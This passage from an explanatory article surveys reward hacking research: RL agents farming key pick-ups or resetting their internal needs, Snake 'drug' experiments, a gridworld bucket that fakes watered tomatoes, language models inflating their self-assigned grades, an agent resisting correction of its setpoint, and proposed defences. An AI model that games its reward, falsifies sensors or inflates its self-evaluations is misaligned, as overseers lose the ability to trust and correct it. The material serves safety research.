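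Farming was a poor strategy. At a growth rate of 1/20, farmers tried to pick up the key more than 130 times per episode. This kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, so the farmers' average total reward was about −0.94. Repeating an action can still be useful, though. At this growth rate, the best route Metoyer found usually included dropping the key and picking it up again once on the way to the goal.

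Without normalization, farming occurred in none of the 100 DoorKey runs with drive-based rewards and no reset. It occurred in all 20 runs with a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door movement, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. That bonus had no limit and no penalty for growing needs, so farming increased the agents' reward. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end.

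### How far the result reaches

The main comparisons are too lopsided to be plausibly due to chance, but they come from a single-author preprint that tested one algorithm, PPO, with nearly fixed settings in two small worlds. The reset was always available and, in the main comparison, carried no penalty. Another algorithm, or PPO with a different randomness bonus, might learn the task despite the reset.

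The evidence that solving the task was the best policy is also limited. Except for the calculation on the smaller grid, Metoyer did this analysis after the experiments, using complete information about 200 layouts. The agents observed only part of each layout, and Metoyer did not work out the best policy under that restriction.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The experiments did not support 9 of them. One unsupported hypothesis was that farming would appear in KeyCorridor. Another was that agents farmed because they found it before they found the goal, but starting them in the goal room early in training did not reduce farming. The central prediction, that the reset would stop agents from learning the task, was correct in both worlds. Metoyer published the code and results, but nobody independently recorded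 when the predictions were made.

### Drugs, buckets and self-assigned grades

In other experiments, the shortcut itself usually offers more reward. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) used the game Snake. The snake grows as it eats, and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. A normal seed gave 20 points and added 1 unit of length. A "drug" fruit gave either 30 points and added 4 units, or 120 points and added 8. The fruit gave more points immediately but fewer per unit of length, and length eventually ends the game.

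Q-learning agents ate slightly more fruit than seeds and scored lower than agents in a game where the fruit had no effect, but Behzadan and colleagues say the difference in consumption was not significant. Their sufficient condition for addiction requires a value above 60, and the stronger fruit gives only about 5.6. The experiment tests whether agents prefer immediate rewards to larger later ones, but not whether they tamper, because the fruit is an ordinary object in the game.

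The garden task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is closer to a falsified need. The agent should water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Both algorithms tested learned to earn high reward while doing poorly at the real task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports a similar result. When the grades that models gave themselves determined their reward, the models inflated those grades without a matching improvement in accuracy.

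### Defences

Everitt and colleagues look for defences that work even if the designer doesn't know which action to penalize. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, so they try to remove the incentive to tamper.

One method is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. The robot that is 3 units short of charge would then use its present setpoint to judge the result of lowering it. By that standard it would still be 3 units short, so the change would gain it nothing. But an agent that considers how a new setpoint would affect its later actions may also resist a designer who wants to correct a bad setpoint. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that plans as if its reward function will never change. Under their assumptions, this agent has no incentive to change the setpoint or to protect it.

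This method doesn't prevent the robot from falsifying its sensor. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's proposal to base reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its latest sensor reading. If the sensor jumps to "full" but the robot knows it hasn't charged, it should still believe that it is 3 units short and receive no reward. This requires a reward function that interprets the robot's beliefs correctly and a robot with enough accurate information to form them.

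The needs of Metoyer's agent are harder to protect in this way because they exist only as stored numbers. After a reset, the agent would be correct to believe that its needs are zero. The designer could instead calculate the needs from the agent's history, such as whether it has picked up the key, and ignore the reset. The agent would then get no reward for the reset, and its needs would still guide it.

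*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method for screening the experiences an agent learns from. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

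In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents with this screening performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. They first needed experience free of reward hacking, so that their estimates reflected the intended task. For Metoyer's tasks, a designer could provide this experience by training agents before adding the reset. But Opryshko and colleagues tested the screening with algorithms that reuse stored experiences, whereas PPO discards each batch after training on it. The screening might also accept a reset, since using the reset once and then solving the task slightly increases total reward.
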